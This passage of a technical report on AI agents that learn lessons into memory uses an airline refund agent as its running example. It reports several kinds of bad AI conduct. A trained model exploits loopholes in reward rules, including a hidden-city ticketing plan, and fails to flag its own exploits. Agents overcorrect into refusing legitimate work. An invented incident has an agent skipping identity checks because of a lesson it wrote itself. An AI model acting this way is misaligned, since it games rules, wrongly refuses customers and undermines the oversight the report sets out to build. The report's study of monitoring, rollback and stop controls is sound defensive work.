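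EDV used 85% more tokens than direct self-reflection to build its memory. With the finished memory, the agent used 21% fewer tokens per task than an agent without memory, so a busy airline could eventually save as many tokens as it used to build the memory.

A greater obstacle is that EDV builds its memory offline, and it needs four attempts at every task from the same starting point. An airline can't cancel a real passenger's booking four times, so it would have to recreate the conversation with a simulated passenger in a test copy of its booking system. Zhu and colleagues did not test an agent that keeps adding lessons while it serves customers, or one whose rules change.

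### The price of strictness

To measure the vote directly, Zhu and colleagues applied it to a pool of candidate lessons that people had labelled as correct or wrong. The reviewers rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and kept 82% of the correct ones. Since 80% of the pool was correct, 1,000 candidates would divide as follows:

- Of 800 correct lessons, the vote keeps 656 and rejects 144.
- Of 200 wrong lessons, the vote keeps 24 and rejects 176.

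Review reduces the share of wrong lessons in memory from 20% to 3.5%, but almost half of the lessons it rejects are correct, and losing them reduces the benefit of memory. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave an agent matched sets of correct and incorrect lessons for 30 tasks in everyday applications. The agent succeeded in 23% of the tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. An organisation that cared only about completed tasks might therefore accept some bad lessons to keep more good ones. Strict review makes more sense for lessons about refunds, because a wrong one can lead to a policy violation every time the agent retrieves it.

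Two models may also make the same mistake. In this pool, one reviewer alone would have approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their errors were independent, both would approve 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons. Both approved 12%, so there is no sign that they shared more errors than chance would produce. However, the pool covered only retail tasks, and its size is unknown. The reviewers had also carried out the tasks themselves, and Zhu and colleagues warn that reviewers may keep the misunderstandings they had while acting.

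Reviewers who read the same policy will also repeat its faults. Under one lesson that EDV stored, the agent should compensate passengers for a delay only if they agree to change or cancel the reservation. This is the literal reading of the clause that Choi and colleagues consider a mistake, and adding reviewers would not correct it.

An airline that copies EDV should change two details of the review instructions. The instructions tell reviewers to reject any lesson the policy already covers, which could remove a reminder to verify identity before paying a refund. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals largely prevented a loss of safety, so such reminders may be worth keeping even if they repeat the policy. The instructions also place the policy and lessons from earlier tasks in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an error in an old lesson for a policy rule.

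### Correcting a lesson instead of rejecting it

Zhu and colleagues also tested how a bad lesson affects later work. They chose new retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson already known to be bad, and ran them in three versions. One kept the lesson, another removed it, and the third corrected its false claim without adding the task's answer.

| Version | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
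|---|---|---|
| Original lesson | 50% | 40% |
| Lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs. The agent made the error in 30% of runs without the lesson, which suggests that the model tends towards this mistake anyway and that a correct lesson helps to counter it. A reviewer who finds a trap should therefore try to correct it before discarding it, but EDV's reviewers cannot correct lessons. The results cover only cases selected because the agent had retrieved a trap, and the number of different tasks behind the 60 runs is unknown. Removing a lesson after an incident is harder, because by then it may have shaped other lessons.

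Review may also affect how many lessons an agent can usefully read. In a test with GLM-4.7, retrieving three lessons instead of one raised the pass rate with EDV from 86.0% to 88.6%, but lowered it with ReasoningBank from 82.5% to 79.3%. The test measured task success, so it doesn't show that reviewed lessons avoid the loss of safety that Zhao and colleagues found when agents retrieved more lessons.

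### Recording where a lesson came from and where it applies

Ding and colleagues propose that each stored record include several fields besides its text, which would also help a reviewer:

- who or what authorised it
- which users, tasks, tools and dates it covers
- which events it came from, and how the agent condensed them
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act
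- which later decisions it influenced

Most memory systems store only the text. Authority was the least common of the survey's six main properties of stored information, appearing in 72 of the 435 works.

The record of the supervisor's waiver of confirmation would list the supervisor, the test booking and the date, and limit the waiver to that deletion. The harness could then withhold the lesson from every other task, which is safer than writing the limit into the lesson and relying on the agent to respect it. Ding and colleagues add that combining records must never widen their scope. For example, a summary of ten lessons about test bookings should still apply only to test bookings.

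Some evidence suggests that such records help agents remember conversations. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) presents MEMIR, a memory system that records the source of each item and marks which items the agent may treat as fact. It outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks of long conversations, though writing the extra fields takes more computation. The benchmarks did not test whether agents followed a company's rules.

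A source record can also be misleading. According to *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a model may omit supporting evidence when it attaches sources to a memory, and a memory may combine true facts in a way the evidence does not justify. For example, a trajectory may show that a passenger had insurance and that the airline refunded the fare. The lesson "insured passengers get refunds" links these facts, but the airline may have paid because it cancelled the flight. A reviewer who checked each fact separately would approve the lesson.

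### Human approval for lessons about permissions

People can't read every lesson a busy agent writes. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and one in ten produces a candidate lesson, reviewing all 200 lessons at three minutes each would take ten hours. If a tenth of them concern permissions, such as when to pay, cancel, grant access or skip a confirmation, reviewing only those would take one hour.

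Software can do part of the sorting. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a filter that combines simple rules with a single judgement by a language model to decide which facts from conversations to store. The filter was 31% faster than systems that leave the whole decision to a model, and the type of content was its most useful signal. But its F1 score, which falls when a filter misses items or wrongly admits them, was only 0.583 out of 1. That is too low for such a filter to approve refund lessons by itself, although the airline could use content type to decide which lessons a person should review.

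The airline should also have a person review any lesson from a task that involved a payment or cancellation tool, even if the lesson sounds harmless, such as advice to offer upset customers an early refund. The reviewer needs to see the trajectory and the relevant policy clause beside the lesson.

None of these studies tested human approval before storage. Products already offer a weaker form of control, in which people inspect memories after the agent has stored them. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets a software project's administrators view and delete the facts its coding agents have stored on GitHub. If a user instead asks an agent to forget one of these shared memories, the agent gives it a lower rating but does not permanently delete it.

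Liang and colleagues showed that an agent can apply even an accurate note too broadly. Before releasing an approved lesson, the airline should therefore still run the probe set with that lesson in memory.

### Expiry and checks before use

An expiry date limits how long a missed mistake can do harm. GitHub uses one for the memory of Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot also stores each fact with references to the lines of code that support it, and checks those lines just before using the fact. GitHub (2026) considered using a separate service to clean up memories in the background instead, but judged it too complex and costly. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), a memory from one repository can't be used in another.

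This works well for code because the current code shows whether the fact is still true. Copilot can even store a fact from a proposed change that the team later rejected, because the check should stop Copilot from using it unless the current code supports it. An airline can check a policy clause the same way, but no booking record can show whether early refunds are good advice, so that lesson needs a reviewer.

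An airline would also need to change the expiry rule before adopting it. GitHub deletes stored facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days, but may restart the 28-day period when Copilot validates and uses one. This removes unused notes about old code, but a similar rule could keep the refund lesson in memory indefinitely if the airline's agent used it every day. A lesson that affects payments should instead expire on a fixed date unless somebody approves it again.

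### Keeping the record and discarding the advice

Some systems store trajectories instead of lessons. For each new task, they write advice from the relevant trajectories and discard it afterwards.

Wang and colleagues proposed this because a bad lesson can lead to more like it. The agent follows the lesson, and a model then draws a similar lesson from the resulting trajectory. This cycle could also mislead a reviewer, because several trajectories would seem to support the lesson. When Wang and colleagues traced lessons back to their sources, those with a harmful-looking ancestor were more often harmful-looking themselves in most of the six settings. But they labelled lessons as harmful-looking only by their association with failed tasks, so the pattern does not prove that errors passed from one lesson to the next.

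Before each task, the Anti-Persistence system chooses how the agent will use its past experience. It can show the agent earlier trajectories directly, or have a model turn them into useful patterns of action, a general strategy or warnings based on failures. It uses the results of similar tasks to learn which option to choose. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, covering household, shopping and science tasks, agents succeeded 59.9% of the time with Anti-Persistence, compared with 53.5% with stored trajectories alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both.

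In four direct comparisons, agents succeeded 3 to 28 percentage points more often when they discarded advice after use than when they stored it. In a shopping test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review lessons before an agent stored them, which raised its success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. Anti-Persistence, which discards advice after use, reached 56.0% in the same test but fell to 44.0% when the researchers added the approved lessons. Lessons that pass review can therefore still make an agent worse, though this was one test with one model.

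*Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, JitMem, on τ²-bench. With GPT-5.4, JitMem raised the pass rate on telecom tasks from 50.2% to 72.6%, while ReasoningBank reached 61.6%. On airline and retail tasks, none of the memory methods tested clearly improved on an agent without memory. On airline tasks, JitMem scored 63.5% and the agent without memory scored 65.0%. The evidence for this approach is therefore weakest for work that involves refund rules. JitMem also makes an extra model call for each task.

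Neither design removes the problem of self-judgement. JitMem stores only trajectories that the acting model judges successful, which can include some that broke a rule. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering out apparent failures improved task success by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with storing every trajectory with a success or failure label.

Discarding advice also changes what the airline can review. The model writes the advice just before the agent uses it, so a person has no time to approve it. But the airline can check the stored trajectories, mostly with software that replays each one through the action checks and the rules about order, and stores only those in which every action complied. No such check exists for a sentence like "offer a refund early if the customer is upset". The airline would still need to review the advice itself occasionally, because a model can draw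 a bad lesson from ten trajectories that all followed the policy.

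## Correcting the agent after a violation

Some bad lessons will get past review, and some violations will get past the action check. When the airline finds one, it has to deal with both the conversation in progress and the agent's memory, because blocking a refund helps only in the current conversation, while a change to memory affects every later passenger.

### Within a conversation

The least disruptive correction is to tell the agent why something was blocked and let it try again. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Its software checks proposed actions, finished files and draft replies, and can ask for a revision when it finds a violation. If there is too little evidence to decide, the check returns "unknown", which does not count as compliance. The software limits the number of revisions so that an agent cannot keep revising indefinitely, and it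 records any violation that remains.

If the agent still can't comply, the harness can hand the conversation to a person, along with the blocked call, the rule and the steps already completed. Without that record, an employee might grant a refund that the check just blocked.

Stopping the agent without a handover is riskier. If it has cancelled a passenger's old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping leaves the passenger with no flight. The harness should stop the agent only when the booking is in a consistent state, or pass the unfinished change to an employee.

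Some tool calls can't be undone. The airline can cancel an unused travel certificate, but it can't take back a home address the agent has disclosed, and a seat released by mistake may already belong to someone else. The airline can list in advance which call reverses each tool's action, and require approval before any call that can't be reversed. A reversal can also harm a passenger, for example if she has already spent the refund, so it should go through the same action check as any other call.

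### Between conversations

The quickest way to protect the next passenger is to quarantine the suspect lesson, which also preserves it for investigators. The airline can then rewrite, delete or release the lesson, or roll back the agent's whole memory.

Correcting the agent in conversation works less well than changing the note it saved. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had simulated users make questionable claims to personal assistants, for example that discarding belongings is never right. In a new session, the assistants' answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs if they had saved it, and in 35.6% if they had not. With one model, MiniMax-M3, editing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, lowering the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% on one software framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% on another. The gain was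 modest, perhaps because models often side with such claims even without a note.

Rewriting keeps the useful part of a lesson, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents repeated an error less often with a corrected lesson than with none. A lesson can be wrong even when many episodes support it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes one such lesson, which advised the agent to keep loading pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page, so the agent stopped after the first page. A person changed the lesson to set an explicit limit and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed the task, and its completion rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

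Deleting a lesson leaves behind whatever the agent learned while following it. To find these derived lessons, the harness needs a log of what the agent read during each task. Let K₀ contain only the bad lesson. The search then repeats one step:

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ {lessons written after a task in which the agent read anything in Kₙ}

The process ends when the set of lessons stops growing. The final set may include harmless lessons, because an agent can read a lesson without using it, so a reviewer should examine the set before deleting all of it.

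Rollback avoids this sorting by restoring a version of memory from before the bad lesson. It also removes every good lesson added after that version and brings back any older lesson the airline has since deleted. The airline therefore has to record its corrections and reapply them after a rollback.

### Repairing work against stored evidence

Developers can also use reflection itself to correct an agent. *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies reflection to an agent's code before delivery. The model labels the code safe or unsafe. If it labels the code unsafe, the system retrieves similar past repairs, adding general secure-coding standards if it finds too few. The model uses this evidence to diagnose and rewrite the code. The system then compiles the result and saves verified repairs for later use.

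The researchers tested four models on programming tasks that covered eight kinds of security weakness. They checked the results with CodeQL, a program that scans code for such weaknesses. The table shows the reported rates in percent, first without the reflection module and then with it.

| Model | Security rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.7 → 96.6 | 88.0 → 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 → 95.0 | 95.2 → 94.9 |
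| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 83.7 → 94.9 | 86.7 → 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 → 97.1 | 91.4 → 94.9 |

Security improved for every model, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper defines the security rate as the share of compiled programs with no detected weakness, yet it reports more secure programs than compiled ones for all four models with the module. Qwen3-Coder-Plus, for example, averaged 23.7 secure programs and 20.2 compiled ones out of 25. The pass rates also nearly equal the share of programs that compiled, so they may not show whether the code worked correctly.

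The system saves code that the model labels safe straight to memory without the later checks, so one wrong label can turn insecure code into an example for future work. It also fell back on the written standards less as its memory grew, from 15% of cases in the first round to none by the fourth. An airline that copied this design would have an agent that corrected refund decisions from its own past repairs and never reread the policy. The airline should attach the current policy clause to every repair.

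### Turning reflections into rules

In *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an agent reflects on failed tasks and stores short, general rules about what to do differently. The agent reads the relevant rules before each action. A separate check then tests the proposed action against a set of constraints. If the action fails the check, the agent tries again or takes a safe default action.

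An agent running on Qwen3-32B collected rules over five rounds on 60 AlfWorld tasks, then used the frozen rules on 74 others. It completed 87.8% of these in a single attempt. Reflexion completed 86.9% after six rounds of reflection on the same 74 tasks, a difference of less than one task. Adding the check raised the agent's rate to 91.4%, or between two and three more tasks. These figures measure completion of household tasks, not compliance with a policy.

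The paper is unclear about which rules the check enforces. The introduction describes constraints stored in memory, but in the method section they come from the environment or the user. If an airline let rules the agent has learned block actions, one mistaken rule could stop every refund of a certain kind. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person validate learned rules before they become hard constraints.

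### Proposing repairs from logs

A separate program can also look for faults after the agent has finished its work. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes one that reads up to 500 recent events from an agent's log, typically from the past day. Fixed rules assign each event an emotional label and an intensity, such as strong frustration for a long delay. The intensity halves every 12 hours, so recent problems count for more. The program then sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and failures.

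VIGIL uses this diagnosis to draft changes to the agent's prompt and code for a person to review. It may rewrite only a marked section of the prompt, and it abandons a change that alters even one character of the section defining the agent's core identity. An airline could put its policy in a similarly protected section.

Cruz tested VIGIL on an artificial reminder agent that told users their reminders were set before the server had confirmed it. VIGIL proposed waiting for confirmation. After the changes, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell from 97 to 8 seconds. But VIGIL already contained a repair pattern for this kind of fault, so the test doesn't show that it can solve unfamiliar problems. VIGIL's diagnostic tool also failed during the test because of a programming error. VIGIL identified the error and suggested a fix, but a person had to apply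 it.

VIGIL's emotional labels make it poorly suited to finding policy violations. It labels a successful event as relief, so it could treat a wrongful refund that went through without an error as something to preserve. An airline would need to label events by whether they complied with policy.

### Whether an agent can correct itself unaided

All three systems use some evidence from outside the model's own judgement, such as a compiler, a constraint or a server log. Early research suggested that such evidence matters. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

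*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether a model can recognise the loopholes it has learned to exploit. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later amendments removed. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to score well under these rules without asking it to look for loopholes. On the real regulations, its strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. When asked to critique its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. It did better when a strategy raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but missed many loopholes that relied on unclear procedures or on interactions between several rules.

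One of the simulated rule systems rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model proposed booking a cheaper, longer trip and getting off at the connection. It also advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking and against checking bags, which would continue to the final stop. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that case. Each step looks like ordinary travel advice, which helps explain why a model might not flag it.

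This training changed the model's weights, and the tests involved written strategies rather than agents with tools. But the researchers also tried an unchanged model that repeatedly proposed strategies while its prompt listed the loopholes already closed. It found 43% of the historical loopholes, so much of the behaviour doesn't depend on retraining. An airline can use an agent's self-critique as an extra warning, but a critique that finds no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

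### What the agent learns from a correction

In an agent that learns, the correction becomes experience too. Suppose the policy requires approval for refunds above $500, and a supervisor corrects the agent for paying $700 after a missed connection. The agent may learn the intended limit, or it may learn only to avoid large refunds for missed connections. It may also become reluctant to pay any refund. The airline can tell these outcomes apart by testing three kinds of case:

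| What the agent learned | $700, missed connection | $700, cancelled flight | $300, missed connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended limit | Asks for approval | Asks for approval | Pays |
| A narrower limit | Asks for approval | Pays | Pays |
| General reluctance | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the original case is the only one repeated, the narrower limit could look like a complete repair. None of the experiments described here included all three kinds of test after an agent was corrected for a policy violation, but several covered part of the problem.

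The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from Liang and colleagues' experiment in which simulated users complained about lenient feedback. Without notes from these conversations, the five Claude models wrongly found flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With the notes, the rate was 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. Notes about skipping confirmation had barely affected Fable 5, so a model that resists one kind of lesson may not resist another. The users complained about feedback in general, and the models were tested on assessing arguments, so these results are only indirect evidence of how a corrected refund agent might behave.

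The loophole experiments show that a correction can be too narrow. After each successful exploit, Liu and colleagues added a model-written rule to close the loophole. Many of these rules targeted the strategy's visible wording but left its underlying method available. In simulations of pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the trained model changed its wording and kept using the same method.

An agent can also remember a correction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues took 29 preferences from real corrections of coding agents and tested six models on later tasks. Without stored rules, the agents followed 31.6% of the preferences. They followed 54.0% when they received the relevant rules as plain text, and 70.1% when each rule also stated when it applied and software checked the result. In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its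 plan, but did not carry it out.

TellOnce creates such rules from conversation. A language model first decides whether a correction should last beyond the current task, then records the required behaviour, its conditions and its exceptions. For rules that software can check, the model also writes examples that comply with the rule, violate it or fall outside its scope. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check takes effect only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the expected result on every example. The out-of-scope examples are especially useful because they can reveal a rule that is too broad.

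In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected agents during one set of tasks. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without further corrections. This table gives the percentage of preference checks the agents violated, with two other memory systems, Mem0 and PGMem, for comparison.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
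| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

Task scores stayed about the same, so the corrections did not make the agents less useful in general. But the agents still violated between an eighth and two thirds of the preferences. These were also personal preferences, which a user may relax at any time. TellOnce gives the user's current instructions priority over learned rules, but an airline could not let a passenger override its refund policy this way.

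The system can also store the boundary with the correction. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a database search for people aged at least 18 that wrongly excludes anyone who is exactly 18. The system tries the corrected search on the same data and stores both versions with the condition "at least". A later request for people strictly above 18 should then keep the original comparison. An airline could similarly store a permitted $500 refund beside a forbidden $501 one.

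### A constructed incident

In this invented incident, a monitor reports that the airline's agent has changed the email address on three bookings without verifying the passenger's identity. The policy requires verification, but the tool for changing contact details has no action check.

The airline first disables the tool, sends such requests to employees and freezes the agent's memory. The freeze stops new lessons, automatic deletions and summaries, so the agent can't alter the evidence or write a lesson about the incident. An engineer also saves a copy of the memory.

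According to the logs, the agent had read the same lesson in all three conversations: "Returning passengers do not need to verify again." It had written this 12 days earlier, after a verified passenger lost her connection and came back two minutes later. A supervisor had told the agent not to repeat the check. The lesson didn't mention that the passenger had already been verified or that she had been gone for only two minutes.

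The agent has read this lesson in 38 conversations, and it wrote six more lessons after those conversations. It wrote another two after reading some of those six. One of these eight lessons is to take the new email address first to save time. It doesn't mention identity, so a search for "verify" would miss it.

The engineer replays one of the conversations ten times with each version of memory. The agent skips the check nine times with the full memory, five times without the original lesson and never without all nine lessons. Deleting only the original lesson would have left about half of the problem. If the agent can also retrieve past trajectories, the airline also has to withhold the 38 conversations, since Liang and colleagues found that transcripts alone could lead to unsafe actions.

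The airline restores the agent's memory to the last tested version from before the original lesson. It reapplies one unrelated deletion made since then, and quarantines the 51 other lessons the agent has since written until somebody reviews them. The rollback does not repair any bookings, so employees read the 38 conversations and find 11 unverified changes. They contact those passengers at their old addresses, because the new ones may belong to someone else.

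A reviewer then drafts a corrected lesson, "always verify identity". The probes show that the agent now verifies passengers before changing an email address or phone number, but also refuses to answer general baggage questions from unverified passengers. The reviewer limits the lesson to tools that reveal or change a booking, and adds that one verification covers the whole conversation. The agent then passes the new probes and the full original set.

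Before reopening the contact tool, the airline adds an action check that requires a verification record. The agent returns first to a tenth of conversations and then to all of them, with memory writes still off. The airline turns writes back on last, and a person reviews any lesson the agent draws from the new check's refusals.

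## How organisations run these controls

After the unverified email changes in the invented incident, somebody had to disable the contact tool, freeze the agent's memory, approve a corrected lesson and decide when to turn memory writes back on. If the airline hasn't already decided who may do each of these things, the agent keeps working while staff look for someone with the authority to act.

### Who decides what

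None of the experiments compared ways of dividing this authority. The table shows a division that an airline could start from.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the refund rules require | The head of refunds, who owns the policy text |
| Whether a lesson about payments or permissions stays in memory | A reviewer who answers to the policy owner |
| Whether an alert shows a real violation | The customer service supervisor on duty |
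| Stopping a tool, memory writes or the whole agent | Any supervisor or engineer on duty |
| Restarting after a stop | The policy owner and the lead engineer together |

The policy owner should also approve the test cases for the action check, because an engineer who mistranslates a clause has in effect changed the policy. Nobody whose bonus depends on short conversations should review lessons, because they would have the same bias as a judge that scores only customer satisfaction.

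A supervisor's authority over one conversation doesn't extend to the agent's memory. In the invented incident, the supervisor could excuse one passenger from a second identity check, but only the policy owner could excuse every returning passenger.

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. A mistaken stop sends passengers to human staff for an hour or so, whereas a bad lesson can keep causing violations until somebody acts. The stop must work without the agent's cooperation, for example by withdrawing the credentials it uses to call its tools. Someone must also be able to use the stop at night. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sickness.

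Software can make some of these stops automatically. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview in which its Defender security product would block coding agents that showed malicious patterns, such as trying to extract sensitive data. It would also alert the security team with details of the incident. But an improper refund looks like ordinary work, so the airline would still need people who know its refund rules.

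Companies also control who may build agents. According to *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft limits its less technical employees to building tools that only retrieve company knowledge, while its software engineers can build agents that take actions. This reduces the number of people who can create a risky agent. An agent that learns also needs a rule about who may approve what it writes after launch.

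### What to record

Microsoft (2026) stated in a press release of 17 November that organisations can observe much of the activity around AI models but often can't reconstruct what happened between a request and its outcome. It also announced a plan to develop open standards for transparency with more than 40 organisations. Microsoft sells products in this area, but the problem is real, and it is worse for an agent whose memory changes from day to day.

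The two functions introduced at the start of the report show which records the airline needs. The agent's answer is y = f_θ(x, M(x)), so to explain a refund, an investigator needs the model (θ), the task as the agent saw it (x) and the lessons it retrieved (M(x)). The policy function is ψ(state, action), so to judge whether the refund was allowed, the investigator needs the booking record at that moment, the exact tool call and the rules then in force. For each task, the airline should therefore keep:

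- the model version and settings, the system prompt and the tool definitions
- the conversation, and every tool call with its arguments and result
- the memory version at the start of the task, and anything the agent wrote during it
- the text of each lesson the agent retrieved, in the order it appeared in context
- the versions of the written policy and the action check's rules
- the check's verdict, its reason and the data it looked up
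- every alert, approval and override, with the time and the name of the person responsible

An investigator needs a record of both the memory version and the lessons the agent retrieved. If the store held 400 lessons and the agent read three, the memory version shows all 400 but not which three it read. Running the search again may not return the same three, because a developer may have changed the retrieval software in the meantime. The investigator still needs the memory version to test a repair, since removing one of the three lessons may lead the agent to retrieve a fourth.

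Srikumar and Nguyen's warning about the cost of full logs hardly applies to lessons. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and retrieves three 600-character lessons in each, it produces about 3.6 megabytes of lesson text to log a day. The airline could keep this text even for the baggage questions that it otherwise records only in summary.

Srikumar and Nguyen also propose a shared format for agent records that covers the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. They want the format to include privacy protections from the start, such as limits on who can read the records and how long a company keeps them. For agents that learn, the format would also need to include the memory version and the lessons the agent retrieved. Lessons need privacy protection too, because an agent may write a passenger's name or illness into one.

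### Products that check actions and settings

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, includes several of the controls described in earlier sections. In *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), Microsoft describes "agent controls", a service that evaluates an agent's actions using fixed rules, trained classifiers or a language model's judgement. In one example, an insurance agent is asked to change a beneficiary, and a rule could require proof of identity while a model looks for signs that somebody is coercing the policyholder.

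The service uses the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format that Microsoft introduced for stating where, when and how software should evaluate an agent's policies. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which describes a public preview, the decision software keeps no state between checks, so each request includes all the information needed for a verdict. The software is also "fail-closed", meaning that it refuses an action when it can't reach a decision. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reports that these checks create a record of the rule, the decision, the evidence and the approval path, but that ACS doesn't manage the agent's memory.

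Foundry's compliance view covers how developers have configured their agents. An administrator can require approved models, tools, network destinations and safety settings, then see which agents break a requirement. In "Audit" mode, the system only reports violations. In "Deny" mode, where a policy supports it, the system also blocks changes that would break the policy. An agent that already breaks the policy keeps running with a warning until somebody fixes it.

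A learning agent can pass all of these configuration checks and still drift. The refund agent that learned to end conversations quickly would have the same model, tools and settings as when it was approved. Microsoft points out that a correctly configured agent can attempt an action that violates a business rule, which is why Foundry checks actions separately.

Another Foundry feature in preview, Safety Rubric Evaluators, comes closer to measuring drift. It turns a written policy into lists of allowed and disallowed behaviour, then scores conversations for how often the agent did something forbidden and how often it refused something legitimate (over-refusal). An airline could use such a tool to score its probe set, once people had checked the generated lists against the policy.

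Some companies instead use a general policy engine such as Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks facts about a proposed action against rules written in a language called Rego. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a commercial product built on it. Customers can limit refund amounts or the recipients of an email, and can change a policy without reinstalling the agent's software. Each saved policy version is permanent, so a log entry can identify the exact rule that applied.

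Arcjet returns its decision to the customer's application, which stops the action, asks a person or gives the agent an explanation. ACS also leaves enforcement to the software that runs the agent. In both designs, a forbidden action can still run if a developer forgot to connect a tool to the check or wrote code that ignores the decision. The airline should test for this by having the agent attempt forbidden calls with every tool and confirming that none runs.

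### Products that connect the records

The evidence about one refund may be spread across the chat system, the agent's logs and the booking database. IBM describes a feature of its Guardium security product, in private preview, that joins such records. It starts with the Claude Compliance API, through which Guardium can obtain records of an organisation's use of Anthropic's Claude. These show the user, the project, the files and conversations involved, and any administrative changes.

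Guardium then adds records from the software that ran the agent and its tools, which show what the agent called, whether the call triggered an approval step and whether it succeeded. Database monitoring adds the table, column or query involved. Guardium matches these records by details such as user identity, time and session number, and arranges them in a single timeline.

For the unverified email changes, such a timeline could show who was in the conversation, which tool the agent called and which booking it altered. IBM's description doesn't include memory versions or retrieved lessons. Without them, an investigator would see the same violation three times and might blame the model or the prompt, when the cause was a sentence the agent had written 12 days earlier. An airline could help investigators trace the violations to that sentence by recording a memory version number with each session.

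These accounts of Foundry, Guardium and Arcjet come from the vendors or from coverage of a product launch. None includes independent measurements of how many violations the product prevents or how many permitted actions it blocks. The experiments on action checks described earlier tested research systems, and most were run by the people who built those systems. They support the general method but don't show that a particular product works.

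### Whether products version or review lessons

Foundry can also store procedures that an agent learns from its work. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) explains that the system examines trajectories for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps. It then writes procedures that state when they apply and what to do, including any required checks. When the agent takes on a similar task, the system adds the relevant procedures to its context. Stating when a procedure applies should reduce overgeneralisation in writing to memory, although Liang and colleagues found that agents also overgeneralise when reading from it.

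Microsoft reports about a 5% improvement with this feature on τ-bench and on STATE-Bench, its own benchmark of business tasks. The measure requires the agent to complete tasks consistently over repeated attempts. Like any pass rate, it doesn't show whether the learned procedures made the agent more or less compliant.

According to Microsoft's *What is memory?*, Foundry's memory is in preview and learns procedures by default. Developers can view, edit and delete individual items and set an expiry period, but the page doesn't mention version history or an approval step before an item takes effect. Microsoft's separate Agent Framework can keep memory in ordinary text files, which developers can put under the same version control as their code.

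Microsoft recommends a much stricter process for changes to an agent's instructions. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* describes the process for an example agent that handles refunds. An optimiser proposes new instructions, an engineer reviews them, and an automated test suite compares the new version with the old one on cases the optimiser has never seen. The tests block a version that submits the same refund twice or claims that a pending refund has gone through. A version that passes handles 5% of new sessions, then 25%, before it replaces the old one.

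A learned procedure can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new line in its instructions, but the memory documentation describes no process for testing one before it is used. An airline that tests every prompt change could therefore still let an untested refund procedure into the agent's context overnight. To avoid this, the airline could turn off procedural memory in live service, let a test copy of the agent learn, and submit the procedures that copy writes as proposed changes to the instructions.

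Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps versions of an agent's memory. *Using agent memory* describes stores of text files that an agent reads and writes between sessions. Every change creates a permanent version linked to the session that made it, and developers can recover the memory as it stood at an earlier time. The event log also shows when the agent opened a memory file, so an investigator can find out which lessons it read. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can trace a memory to the agent it came from and roll back to an earlier version.

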